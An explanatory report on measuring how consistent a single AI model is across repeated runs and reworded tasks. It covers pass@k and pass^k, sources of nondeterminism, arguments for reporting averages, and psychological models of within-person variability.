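# Measuring how consistent a single AI model is across equivalent tasks

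## What it means for a model to be consistent

A model is consistent to the extent that its results stay the same when it repeats a task or attempts another that differs only in details that should not matter. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not always give the same answer to the same question. Developers usually compare these models by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). Accuracy does not show whether the model would get the same questions right on a second attempt.

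In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked models available in early 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Each model was asked ten times in identical words, through the software of Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models. OpenAI's GPT-5 was inconsistent, choosing driving in seven runs and walking in three. It pointed out that the car had to be there when it chose driving, but wrote about fuel efficiency when it chose walking.

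In an earlier round, Wunderlich had asked each model the question once. Eleven of the 53 models passed that round, including GPT-5, but only five of the eleven were right in all ten later runs. One of the eleven, Perplexity's Sonar, was wrong in all ten. GLM-4.7 failed the single attempt and then succeeded six times out of ten. Even ten runs are a small sample, since seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

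### Two kinds of inconsistency

In this report, an *item* is one question or task in one exact wording, and a *run* is one attempt by a model at one item. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the terms "task" and "trial" for these, and a run is also called a rollout in some papers. A *task family* is a set of items that are meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty and differ only in surface details. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses families of four.

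Whoever writes the test judges whether two items belong in one family. Items that put a car wash 50 meters away and 100 meters away make a plausible pair. A version that put it ten kilometers away would fit badly, because the distance alone would push a model toward the right answer.

GPT-5's seven out of ten is an example of inconsistency between runs of the same item. This kind of inconsistency may not show in a total score. *CrossProjection* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can locate the same place in different views of a building, tested each model twice on the same 96 questions. One model, Terra, scored 46 both times, even though ten of its answers changed from right to wrong and ten others changed from wrong to right.

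A model can answer equivalent items inconsistently even when repeated runs agree perfectly. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested small multiplications on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with randomness switched off. The model got every product right for numbers up to 15 when the prompt gave the bare expression and told it to answer with only the integer, but it made a mistake on the same arithmetic, with numbers no larger than 13, when the prompt gave it the role of a calculator and asked it to "compute" the product.

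A tester needs to run each item several times to tell the two kinds apart. If a model answers one version of a question correctly and a reworded version incorrectly, with only one run of each, the new wording may have caused the error, or the model may fail both versions some of the time. Some benchmarks mix the two kinds by design. *τ-bench* (2024) tests models on customer service for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The customer's request stays the same across runs but the conversation varies, so a repeated run is also partly a reworded item.

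A model can be consistent in either sense and still be wrong. In the car wash test, 33 of the 53 models chose walking in all ten runs, which makes them as consistent as the five that always chose driving, the correct answer. One pair of questions in *CrossProjection* concerns two bedrooms at opposite ends of a floor that are close to mirror images of each other. Each bedroom is the right answer to one of the two questions. The model Sol picked the same bedroom in all 12 of its responses, even though the labels and colors of the options changed, so it was right half the time.

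Stable total scores can cause the same confusion. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models repeatedly on questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, and found that overall scores varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points between runs. The paper warns that a model this steady may still be systematically wrong, for instance by misreading restrictive wording every time. Terra's results also suggest that individual answers can vary even when the total is steady.

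Comparisons with people also need care. Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose driving and observes that GPT-5 is about as reliable as the average human. But each person answered only once, so the figure measures how much people disagree with each other, not how often one person would change their answer if asked ten times.

### Measuring success over several runs

Two measures are common in the literature. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs is correct, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs are correct. When k is 1, both equal ordinary accuracy. *pass@k* comes from tests of code-writing models, where automatic checks can pick out one working program from several attempts. *τ-bench* introduced *pass^k* for work such as customer service, where a business needs the model to succeed every time.

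Researchers estimate both from a somewhat larger number of runs. If a model makes n runs at an item and c of them succeed, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula for pass^k gives the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. The formula for pass@k subtracts from 1 the share that contain only failures. GPT-5's ten runs at the car wash question form 45 possible pairs. Of these, 21 pairs consist of two successes and 3 of two failures, so pass^2 is 21/45, or 47%, and pass@2 is 42/45, or 93%. For four runs, pass^4 falls to 17% and pass@4 reaches 100%, because only three runs failed and any selection of four must include a success.

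A simpler method is to raise the observed success rate to the fourth power, which gives 0.7⁴, or 24%. This overestimates pass^k on average, because lucky samples raise the estimate more than equally unlucky ones lower it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas assume the runs are exchangeable, which holds when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) would violate this assumption if it deleted a file in its first run that it needed in its second. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for agents, adds that pass^k can be read as a forecast only if fresh attempts are independent of one another and use the same fixed configuration. If a company changes its instructions to the model after testing, the estimate strictly speaking no longer applies.

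### Two models with the same accuracy

Two imaginary models take the same test repeatedly. Model A always solves the same 90% of the items and always fails the other 10%. Model B solves each item 90% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 90%.

Model A solves 90% of the items in all four runs and fails the other 10% in all four, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. Model B fails an item in all four runs with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so its pass@4 is 99.99%. It solves an item in all four runs with probability 0.9⁴, so its pass^4 is 65.6%.

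| Runs (k) | Model A, pass@k | Model A, pass^k | Model B, pass@k | Model B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 90% | 90% | over 99.99% | 43.0% |

Models A and B are the extreme cases. Let p be a model's chance of solving a particular item in one run. The model's pass^k on the whole test is the average of pᵏ over all items. Since pᵏ is never greater than p, pass^k is never greater than accuracy, and the two are equal only if every p is 0 or 1, as with Model A. For a fixed accuracy, pass^k is lowest when p is the same for every item, as with Model B. If we know only that a model's accuracy is 90%, we can therefore conclude only that its pass^4 is between 65.6% and 90% and, by the same reasoning, that its pass@4 is between 90% and 99.99%.

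With Model B, a user can ask three times and take the majority answer, which on a two-choice question raises the success rate from 90% to 97.2% if the runs are independent. Asking Model A again doesn't help, but a user who learns which items it fails can give those to someone else and rely on it completely for the rest. Anthropic's guide describes pass@k as climbing toward 100% and pass^k as falling toward zero as k grows. This is true of Model B and of any item that a model only sometimes solves, but not of Model A.

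Real models fall in between. *Bank-World* gave 25 tasks to a Gemini model from Google and an Opus model from Anthropic, with eight attempts at each task. Gemini never fully passed 6 tasks and passed the other 19 only some of the time. Opus never fully passed 8, passed 11 some of the time and passed 6 every time. Which model ranks higher depends on the measure. If one success in eight is enough, Gemini leads with 76% of tasks against 68%. If all eight attempts must succeed, Opus leads with 24% against zero. Gemini's lead is only two tasks and could easily be chance, while Opus's lead is six tasks.

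Results as they are usually published would not show any of this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers on agents report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs the figure is based on.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Most of the variation between runs comes from deliberate random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model uses the chosen token when computing the next step, so one unusual draw early on can lead to a different line of argument and a different answer.

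A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Users cannot always set the temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing personal details from medical notes, found that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting when accessed through Amazon's cloud service.

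A model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which should make it perfectly repeatable. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can slightly change a sum. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the computation can be fully deterministic for any given batch, but users cannot control which batch their request lands in. The resulting differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes how they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal probabilities, after which the two texts may diverge.

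Engineers can remove this numerical source of variation, but doing so slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a version of the serving software SGLang whose calculations do not depend on the batch.

The wording of a prompt changes the probabilities themselves, before any random draw, so fixing the random seed or using exact arithmetic does not remove its effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car wash question with a distance of 100 meters. When a short template for structured reasoning was the only instruction, the model chose driving in 20 of 20 runs, and then in 100 of 100. When the same template was inside a longer prompt of the kind that commercial products use, it chose driving in 6 of 20 runs, and inside another such prompt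 it never did. The longer prompts also contained other instructions, so these items are only loosely equivalent. *Dating the Model* (2026) is a purer case because it changed only the current date in the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. In a test of one small model, that shifted accuracy more than batch size or the type of hardware did.

### Four views of what to measure

Researchers disagree about which of these quantities an evaluation should put first. Some favor averages because they consider a mean score over many items, with a proper margin of error, the most dependable basis for comparing models. Others want to measure within-model variability directly. They treat the spread of a single model's results as a characteristic of that model, borrowing from psychological research on how one person's performance changes from one occasion to the next. A third group focuses on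 the ceiling-to-floor gap, the difference between what a model achieves when one success is enough and what it achieves when every attempt must succeed. They take this gap as the part of the model's ability that users cannot count on. Those most worried about rare failures want to know how likely a model's worst outputs are and how much harm they would do, though such outputs may be too infrequent to show up in an ordinary test.

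## The case for reporting averages

Suppose a company uses a model to answer 10,000 customer requests a month, and each wrong answer costs $5 in staff time to correct. If the model fails 10% of requests on average, the company should expect 1,000 failures a month, costing $5,000. Models A and B, both 90% accurate, would cost it the same, even though A always fails the same items and B fails every item occasionally.

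The argument for averages generalizes from this example. Let N be the number of requests and c the cost of one failure. If costs add up, and if each request is a random draw from the same population, then

expected cost = N × c × (1 − average success rate)

The formula holds even when failures tend to occur together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not its parts are independent. If some failures cost more than others, the company can weight each one by its cost, and the result is still an average. The argument also doesn't depend on whether more capable models are more consistent, or on whether faulty scoring causes some of the spread.

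A random request has a 10% chance of failing with either Model A or Model B. When the draws are also independent, the number of failures in a month has the same probability distribution for both models, so they have the same risk of a bad month as well as the same expected cost. Consistency matters only when the same item, or a closely related one, comes up more than once.

### Estimating the average well

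A benchmark has to represent the population of requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population", so a tester can calculate a margin of error for the score. For pass/fail questions, the standard error of an accuracy s over n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions, so a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 42% to 58%.

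Repeated runs narrow the interval, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question reduce the variance of the average by a third and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The benefit also varies by model. When the job-search company Indeed measured whether telling small models to think step by step improved their answers to math questions, five runs per question cut the width of the interval by more than half for Qwen 3 8B but by only 3% for Gemma 3 12B.

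Standard errors need a correction for task families, because four rewordings of one question are not four independent pieces of evidence. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for the grouping. Comparisons between models can be much more precise if both models answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that question-by-question comparison and repeated runs together lower the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

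### Best and worst scores depend on the number of attempts

Adding runs changes the expected values of the ceiling and the floor, but not of the average. The table shows a model that succeeds in 99% of independent runs on an item.

| Runs | At least one succeeds | All succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 96% | 4 points |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 85% | 15 points |
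| 100 | over 99.99% | 37% | 63 points |

The model is the same in every row, so a reliability gap of 15 points can't be interpreted unless the tester also states the number of runs. Similarly, the gap between a model's best and worst scores across wordings grows with the number of wordings tested. If accuracy across wordings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average gap is 3.4 points with two wordings, about 9 with ten, and about 15 with a hundred.

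This growth is inherent in some published evidence of inconsistency. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers to original questions and up to five paraphrases of each. The share of questions with the same answer across all versions fell steadily as the number of paraphrases rose. It could not have risen, because once two answers to a question differ, adding another paraphrase cannot make them all agree. The size of the fall is informative only when reported with the number of paraphrases.

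Minima and maxima are also usually noisier than means. Unusually high and low results partly cancel in a mean, but a single unusually low result can change the minimum a lot. For bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the minimum has one of 0.43. With 400 draws, the mean's standard deviation would halve, but the minimum's would fall by less than a fifth. The exception is when scores cluster at a limit such as 100%, because the maximum soon reaches that limit and stops changing.

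Small errors in a success rate also become large errors in a floor. If the model in the table really succeeds 98% of the time rather than 99%, its chance of 16 successes in a row is 72%, not 85%. Real differences between models grow in the same way, so this is more of a problem for forecasting than for ranking.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models 80 times on problems from mathematics competitions and checked how many runs each measure needed to settle on the final ranking. They took the final ranking to be the ranking by average after all 80 runs, which gave averages an advantage. On one competition, the ranking by average took about 44 runs to settle and the best version of pass@k took about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On a third, AIME 2025, even the ranking by average did not stabilize within 80 runs. Measures that require every run to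 succeed can rank models differently from averages however much data there is, as happened with Gemini and Opus on *Bank-World*.

### Variance and the success rate

For a single pass/fail item, the spread of results adds nothing to the success rate. If a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0 and the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of the results is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

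The variance of a pass/fail score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing. It is 0.21 when p is 70% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. You can therefore calculate the variance from p and, if runs are independent, pass@k and pass^k too. With graded scores, the average doesn't determine the variance. An average of 7 out of 10 for an essay could come from a model that always earns 7 or from one that earns 4 half the time and 10 the other half.

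The formula also applies to a whole benchmark, with average accuracy in place of p, but there the total has two parts:

total variance = variance of p between items + average of p(1 − p) within items

Accuracy determines the total variance in a model's scores, but not how much of it comes from differences between items and how much from differences between runs. Models A and B both have a total variance of 0.09, but all of A's comes from differences between items and all of B's comes from differences between runs. Wang found that the split also changed with temperature on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from repeated runs at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Miller warns testers not to lower the temperature just to make results steadier, since this may turn variation between runs into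 variation between questions, which further runs cannot average out.

Models can therefore behave quite differently on two benchmarks with the same average score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) uses a statistical model to separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards agency, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on the task about tables of data than on the one about logical fallacies, where more of the variation came from repeated attempts.

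Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, gave a small OpenAI model 27 questions that required web searches. Its average success rate was about 54%, but by their best estimate only six questions had a success rate above 90%. They also compared two models on 80 conversational prompts. Each model won about half the time overall, but the judge favored one more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts and the other just as strongly on about 20. Someone whose work resembled one of those groups of prompts would have good reason to prefer the model that did better on it.

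The distribution of p also determines how much a user gains from trying again. A model with a 50% chance of success on every item fails ten times in a row on only 0.1% of them. If its success rates are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, its accuracy is still 50%, but it fails ten times in a row on 1/11 of the items, or 9%. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the chance of repeated failure fell exponentially with more attempts on each of 128 mathematics problems, but the average across problems fell much more slowly because a few had extremely low success rates.

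### Averaging over wordings

A test that uses one wording gives an average for that wording only. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using some 5,000 paraphrased instructions and 6.5 million test instances, and showed how misleading a single wording could be for models of the time. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven with one wording and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

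Mizrahi and colleagues proposed scoring models over many paraphrases and choosing the score to suit its use. They recommended the average over wordings to developers who publish results for a new model. A company that builds one application around a fixed instruction should compare models by their best wording instead. For a platform with many different tasks, they suggested a combined score:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

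On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best wording and 0.17 on average, which gives a combined score of 0.32. None of the three scores uses the worst wording.

The best-wording score tends to rise as a tester tries more wordings, even if they are all equally good. Suppose a tester tries 240 equally good wordings, each on its own sample of 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50%. The best wording will score about 14 points above the average by chance alone. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the winning wording on new questions, which removes this chance advantage. The score still depends on how many wordings the tester tries, because a longer search may find one that really is better.

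Later work still uses many wordings but is more cautious about the best one. Wang treats prompt formatting as another source of noise that a tester can measure by varying it. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) notes that the best paraphrase is hard to pick reliably and reports the median gain among paraphrases that beat the original prompt. This median is still an optimistic forecast because it excludes every paraphrase that did worse.

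### Where the assumptions fail

The harm from several errors is often not the sum of the harm from each. Suppose each customer sends the same identically worded request once a week. With Model A, a tenth of customers get a wrong answer every week and the rest never do. With Model B, every customer has a 10% chance of a wrong answer each week, independent of other weeks. If customers leave after a single wrong answer, the company loses 10% of them in four weeks with A and 34% with B. If they leave only after four wrong answers in a row, it still loses 10% with A but only about one in 10,000 with B. Which model is better depends on how many wrong answers customers will tolerate, and accuracy can't help the company choose because it is 90% for both.

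This example depends on customers repeating the same requests. If every weekly request were a new random draw, the two models would lose the same share of customers under either rule. The case for averages is therefore stronger than it first appears for a service that handles unrelated requests, and weaker for one that handles the same few requests repeatedly.

Testers also need a different average for a system that combines several runs. A majority vote can be right more often than a single run, as with Model B on two-choice questions, and the single-run average would then understate the system's accuracy. Indeed advises testers to measure whatever the deployed system will do.

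Plain accuracy is a poor guide when one error can be catastrophic, though the expected-cost argument still holds. Suppose two models each fail 100 times in 10,000 requests. The first model's failures cost $1 each, for a total of $100. The second model's failures cost the same except for one that costs $1 million, so its total exceeds $1 million. Average cost would show the difference only if the test included the rare failure, and a test of 1,000 requests would miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 about 90% of the time. An organization that could not survive the loss would also have no later successes to offset it. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft US guidance on testing, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and argues for making reliability an objective of evaluation in its own right.

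Users do not always choose their wording at random. Testing software often puts an English template around questions in other languages. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that a small Spanish model did better when the words for "question" and "answer" were also in Spanish. People who write entirely in Spanish get this benefit every time, so an average over both templates would understate how well the model works for them. Similarly, a company that has built one instruction into its product still needs an average, but only over its own requests in its own wording. For Falcon-Instruct-7B on the rhyming task, that could mean 0.74 instead of 0.17.

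## The case from psychology for studying variation within one individual

*Cognitive variability* is the differences in one person's performance across moments or settings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science introduces it with the example of two children who each try several times to remember lists of up to ten digits. Both recall six digits on average, but Charles's results vary widely between tries while Ada's hardly change. Psychologists have long focused more on averages, but variability has its own causes and consequences. People with more attention problems tend to vary more, and methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), strongly affects how much their response times vary.

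Early test theory treated variation in one person's scores as measurement error. Psychologists only gradually came to see it as a fact about the person, and the proposal to measure how much a single AI model's results vary builds on that change of view.

### Variation as error

Classical test theory, the standard account of mental testing for much of the twentieth century, starts from a simple equation:

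X = T + E

In the equation X = T + E, X is a person's score on one occasion, T is their true score and E is error. The true score is the average the person would get over endless repetitions of the test, so the errors average zero by definition. A true score can still be incorrect. If a kitchen scale always reads 500 grams too high, its true score is also 500 grams too high.

Nobody can give a person the same test endlessly, because people remember the questions. Psychologists therefore write parallel forms, two tests on which each person has the same true score and the same error variance. This was the original notion of equivalent tests, and a task family applies it to a handful of items. If the errors on the two forms are unrelated, the scores correlate across people only because of differences in true scores. The correlation between the forms is then

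reliability = variance of T / variance of X = 1 − (variance of E / variance of X)

If a group's true scores have a variance of 100 and the errors have a variance of 25, the reliability is 100/125, or 0.80. A selective school might give the same test to students whose true scores have a variance of only 25. With the same error variance, the reliability would drop to 0.50, although these students are no less consistent. Reliability can drop for the same reason on a benchmark where the leading AI models have nearly equal scores.

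Reliability in this sense describes a test in a particular group, so it cannot show how consistent one individual is. It also uses the group's average error variance, which is 25 if everyone has an error variance of 25, but also if half the group has 5 and the other half has 45. The average would therefore not distinguish Charles from Ada.

### From error to a property of the person

Raymond Dodge argued in *Science* in 1924 that variability in performance was as real as average performance and as worth studying. Fiske and Rice's 1955 review, "Intra-individual response variability", treated the subject more rigorously and distinguished three types. In type I, a person responds differently to the same stimulus in the same circumstances, and the order of the responses does not matter. In type II, the order matters because one response affects the next. In type III, the stimulus or the situation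 has changed.

Repeated runs of one item show type I variability in an AI model, and rewordings show something close to type III. To find out whether these two kinds of variability are related in people, Hills and Raine (1957), in *Measuring Intra-Individual Variability Within One Testing*, gave a sentence-completion test twice within a few hours and looked at variability between the two sittings and across similar items in a single sitting. An AI model can have little of the first kind and much of the second, like the repeatable but prompt-sensitive model in Sato's multiplication test.

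Lumsden went further in "Person reliability" (1977), arguing that unreliability could be a property of the person taking the test. Lumsden divided changes in a person into trends (long-term development), swells (slower ups and downs) and tremors (momentary fluctuations). A tester can estimate the tremors from a *person characteristic curve*, which plots one person's chance of success against the difficulty of the items. The curve falls steeply for someone with a steady ability, who solves almost everything below a certain difficulty and almost nothing above it. It is flatter when ability fluctuates, because the person misses some easy items and solves some hard ones.

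One way to write this down is to treat ability at each moment as a draw from a bell curve with mean θ and standard deviation σ. The person solves an item of difficulty b whenever the draw is higher than b. The chance of success is then

P(success) = Φ((θ − b) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table compares two test-takers with the same mean ability.

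| Difficulty of the item | Steady (σ = 0.5) | Fluctuating (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below mean ability | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| Equal to mean ability | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above mean ability | 2.3% | 30.9% |

Both average 50% on a test with equal numbers of these items. The steady one resembles Model A from the earlier examples, and the fluctuating one is closer to Model B.

A flat curve can also occur because an individual finds different items hard than other test-takers do. Testers usually judge an item's difficulty by how many other test-takers fail it. An AI model that knew law thoroughly and no chemistry would have a flat curve on a mixed test even if it gave exactly the same answers every time. Running the model on the same test repeatedly would show which explanation was right. This is harder to do with people because they can remember their earlier answers.

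### Traits as distributions of states

Personality psychologists disagreed for decades about whether traits such as extraversion exist, because the same person may be talkative at a party and quiet in a seminar. Studies that compared people's behavior in two situations found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4.

Fleeson (2001), in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, reported three studies that followed people through two to three weeks of everyday life. In studies of this type, participants carry a small device and rate their current behavior several times a day, from 1 to 7, on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. This produces a distribution of ratings for each person on each trait.

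Fleeson reports in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that the typical participant showed nearly every level of every trait. The standard deviation within a typical person was larger than the standard deviation between different people's averages. But those averages were stable, with a person's average in one week correlating at about 0.9 with their average in another.

Larger samples show the same pattern. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* followed more than 900 people for six days and found that differences between people accounted for only 16% of the variance in extraversion and 26% in neuroticism and agreeableness. The rest was variation within people, including any measurement error. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites a range of 18% to 33% for the five traits.

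Averaging explains how behavior can vary so much while weekly means hardly move. Let r be the share of variance that lies between people. If the ratings are otherwise independent, the correlation between two averages of n ratings each is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between two single ratings is just r, which is 0.16 for extraversion and 0.26 for agreeableness. Between weekly averages of 35 ratings, five a day, it rises to 0.87 for extraversion and 0.92 for agreeableness. An evaluation that averages many runs can therefore rank AI models almost identically each time, even if one run is a poor predictor of the next.

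Fleeson also found that the amount of variability was itself characteristic of a person. People who varied more than others in one half of their data tended to do so in the other half too. Those whose extraversion varied most also responded most strongly to relevant cues, such as the time of day and the number of other people present, so at least some of the variation was an orderly reaction to circumstances.

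An ordinary questionnaire doesn't show how much a person's behavior varies. Two people might both choose 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, one because they nearly always act that way and the other because their behavior ranges over the whole scale. One possible remedy, described in *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model*, is to let people mark a lower and an upper bound instead of a single point.

It is less certain whether individual variability is stable over longer periods. Shryock, Condon and Weston write in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect* that it is unclear how much a person's standard deviation of emotion reflects a lasting difference rather than a passing state. A measure of variability might also partly measure the person's mean. According to *How Stable, Really?*, later work by Fleeson and Gallagher found that people's standard deviations were related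 to their trait levels.

### Correcting variability for the mean

A scale with fixed limits makes such a relationship almost unavoidable. Someone who averages 9.5 out of 10 has little room to vary, whereas someone who averages 5 has a lot. In "Sidelining the mean" (2018), Mestdagh and colleagues proposed dividing the observed standard deviation by the largest one possible at that mean. For a scale from a to b with mean M, this is approximately

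relative variability = standard deviation / √((M − a) × (b − M))

The denominator is the standard deviation the scores would have if each one lay at either the top or the bottom of the scale. The full index also adjusts for the number of observations.

On a scale from 0 to 10, a standard deviation of 1 gives a relative variability of 0.20 when the mean is 5. When the mean is 9.5, the same standard deviation gives 0.46, because the largest possible standard deviation is only 2.2. The index becomes unstable when the mean is very close to either end of the scale, because its denominator, the largest possible standard deviation, approaches zero and one unusual score can change the result a lot.

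The index is useless for single pass/fail runs because every result lies at one end of the scale, which makes the index always 1. It is informative if the tester first estimates a success rate for each item and then measures the spread of those rates. Model A then scores 1 because its rates are all 0% or 100%, and Model B scores 0 because its rates are all the same. The square of the index is the share of total variance that comes from differences between items.

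### Why results about groups may not hold for individuals

Suppose a slow typist writes 40 words a minute and makes six errors a page, while an expert writes 80 words a minute and makes two. Across typists, faster typing goes with fewer errors. But if either typist types ten words a minute faster than usual, they make two more errors a page. Someone who knew only the comparison between typists would wrongly advise both of them to type faster to reduce their errors.

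Molenaar (2004), in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science*, made a general argument from problems like this one. ("Idiographic" research studies individuals in their own right.) Psychologists mostly analyze differences between people, then apply the results to what happens within a person. The ergodic theorems, classical results in mathematics, give the conditions under which that step is valid. Roughly, every individual must follow the same statistical rules, and those rules must not change over time. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, conclude that these conditions rarely hold, and that when they don't, researchers need to analyze variation within individuals.

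The theorems show that someone has to check whether a group result misleads, but they do not prove that any particular one does. A fixed version of an AI model comes closer than a person to meeting the second condition, since it does not learn or age between fresh runs. The first condition is more doubtful because models differ in training and design. For example, if the models that write longer answers are more accurate on a leaderboard, that may be because they are larger. Asking one of them to write more would not necessarily make it more accurate.

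### A mean and a variance for each individual

Standard mixed-effects models, the usual statistical tool for repeated measurements, give each person their own mean but assume that everyone varies by the same amount around it. In 2008 Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas removed that assumption in order to study changes in adolescents' moods. Their mixed-effects location-scale model gives each individual a mean (the location) and a variance (the scale). Without predictors, its equations are

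y_ij = μ + u_i + e_ij

e_ij ~ N(0, σ_i²)

log σ_i² = τ + ω_i

The score of individual i on occasion j is y_ij, and μ is the average for the whole group. The location effect u_i is the difference between that individual's mean and μ. The residual e_ij is how far the score on occasion j falls from that individual's mean, and it follows a normal distribution with variance σ_i². In the third equation, τ is the typical log variance, and the scale effect ω_i raises or lowers it for each individual. Using the logarithm keeps the variance above zero.

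Across individuals, u and ω follow a joint bell-shaped distribution and may be correlated. A negative correlation would mean that individuals with higher averages tend to vary less.

The example below replaces people with two AI models that each write the same essay five times, for a grade out of 100.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 68, 70, 71, 69, 72 | 54, 89, 74, 64, 89 |
| Mean | 70 | 74 |
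| Location effect (u), with μ = 72 | −2 | +2 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 237.5 |
| Log variance | 0.92 | 5.47 |
| Scale effect (ω), with τ = 3.19 | −2.28 | +2.28 |

Model D has the better average, but its standard deviation is 15.4 points, compared with 1.6 for Model C. If the pass mark is 60 and grades follow a bell curve, D fails about 18% of the time and C almost never fails.

A standard mixed model would get this backward because it would give both AI models the average variance of 120 (a standard deviation of 11 points). C would then appear to fail 18% of the time and D only 10%, because C has the lower mean.

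Five runs give only a rough estimate of spread. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 9 to 44 points for D and about 1 to 4.5 for C. The two standard deviations clearly differ, but a tester could not say by how much. It takes about 50 runs to reduce the standard error of a standard deviation to a tenth of its value.

Two models are also too few to estimate how scale effects are distributed, so the table illustrates the arithmetic rather than a real fit. With data from dozens of models, the joint estimate would move extreme values based on few runs toward the group average. This can help considerably in research with people. *Modeling intraindividual means and variances from ecological momentary assessment data* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared location-scale estimates of each person's mean and variance with the usual formulas. The location-scale estimates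 were consistently more accurate, according to *Data analysis for behavioral medicine*, the introduction to the journal issue containing the study.

Researchers can also add predictors to the variance. A tester could write

log σ_ij² = τ + γ × w_ij + ω_i

where w_ij is 1 for a reworded item and 0 for the original. If γ came out at 0.69, rewording would double the variance. Another version lets the differences between individuals depend on a predictor. In *A Latent Variable Mixed-Effects Location Scale Model*, people who reported more daily stressors also differed more from one another in their average mood.

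Pass/fail results need a further change because the success rate alone determines their variance. The tester can model the log odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), and let their spread across the items in a task family differ between AI models. The scale effect then describes how much a model's log odds vary across equivalent items. Estimating it requires several runs of each item.

### The worst performance rule

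A person's variability may also indicate their ability. Larson and Alderton (1990) ranked each person's response times on a simple task from fastest to slowest and divided them into bands. They then correlated the average time in each band with intelligence scores across people. The slowest responses predicted intelligence best and the fastest predicted it least, a pattern they called the worst performance rule.
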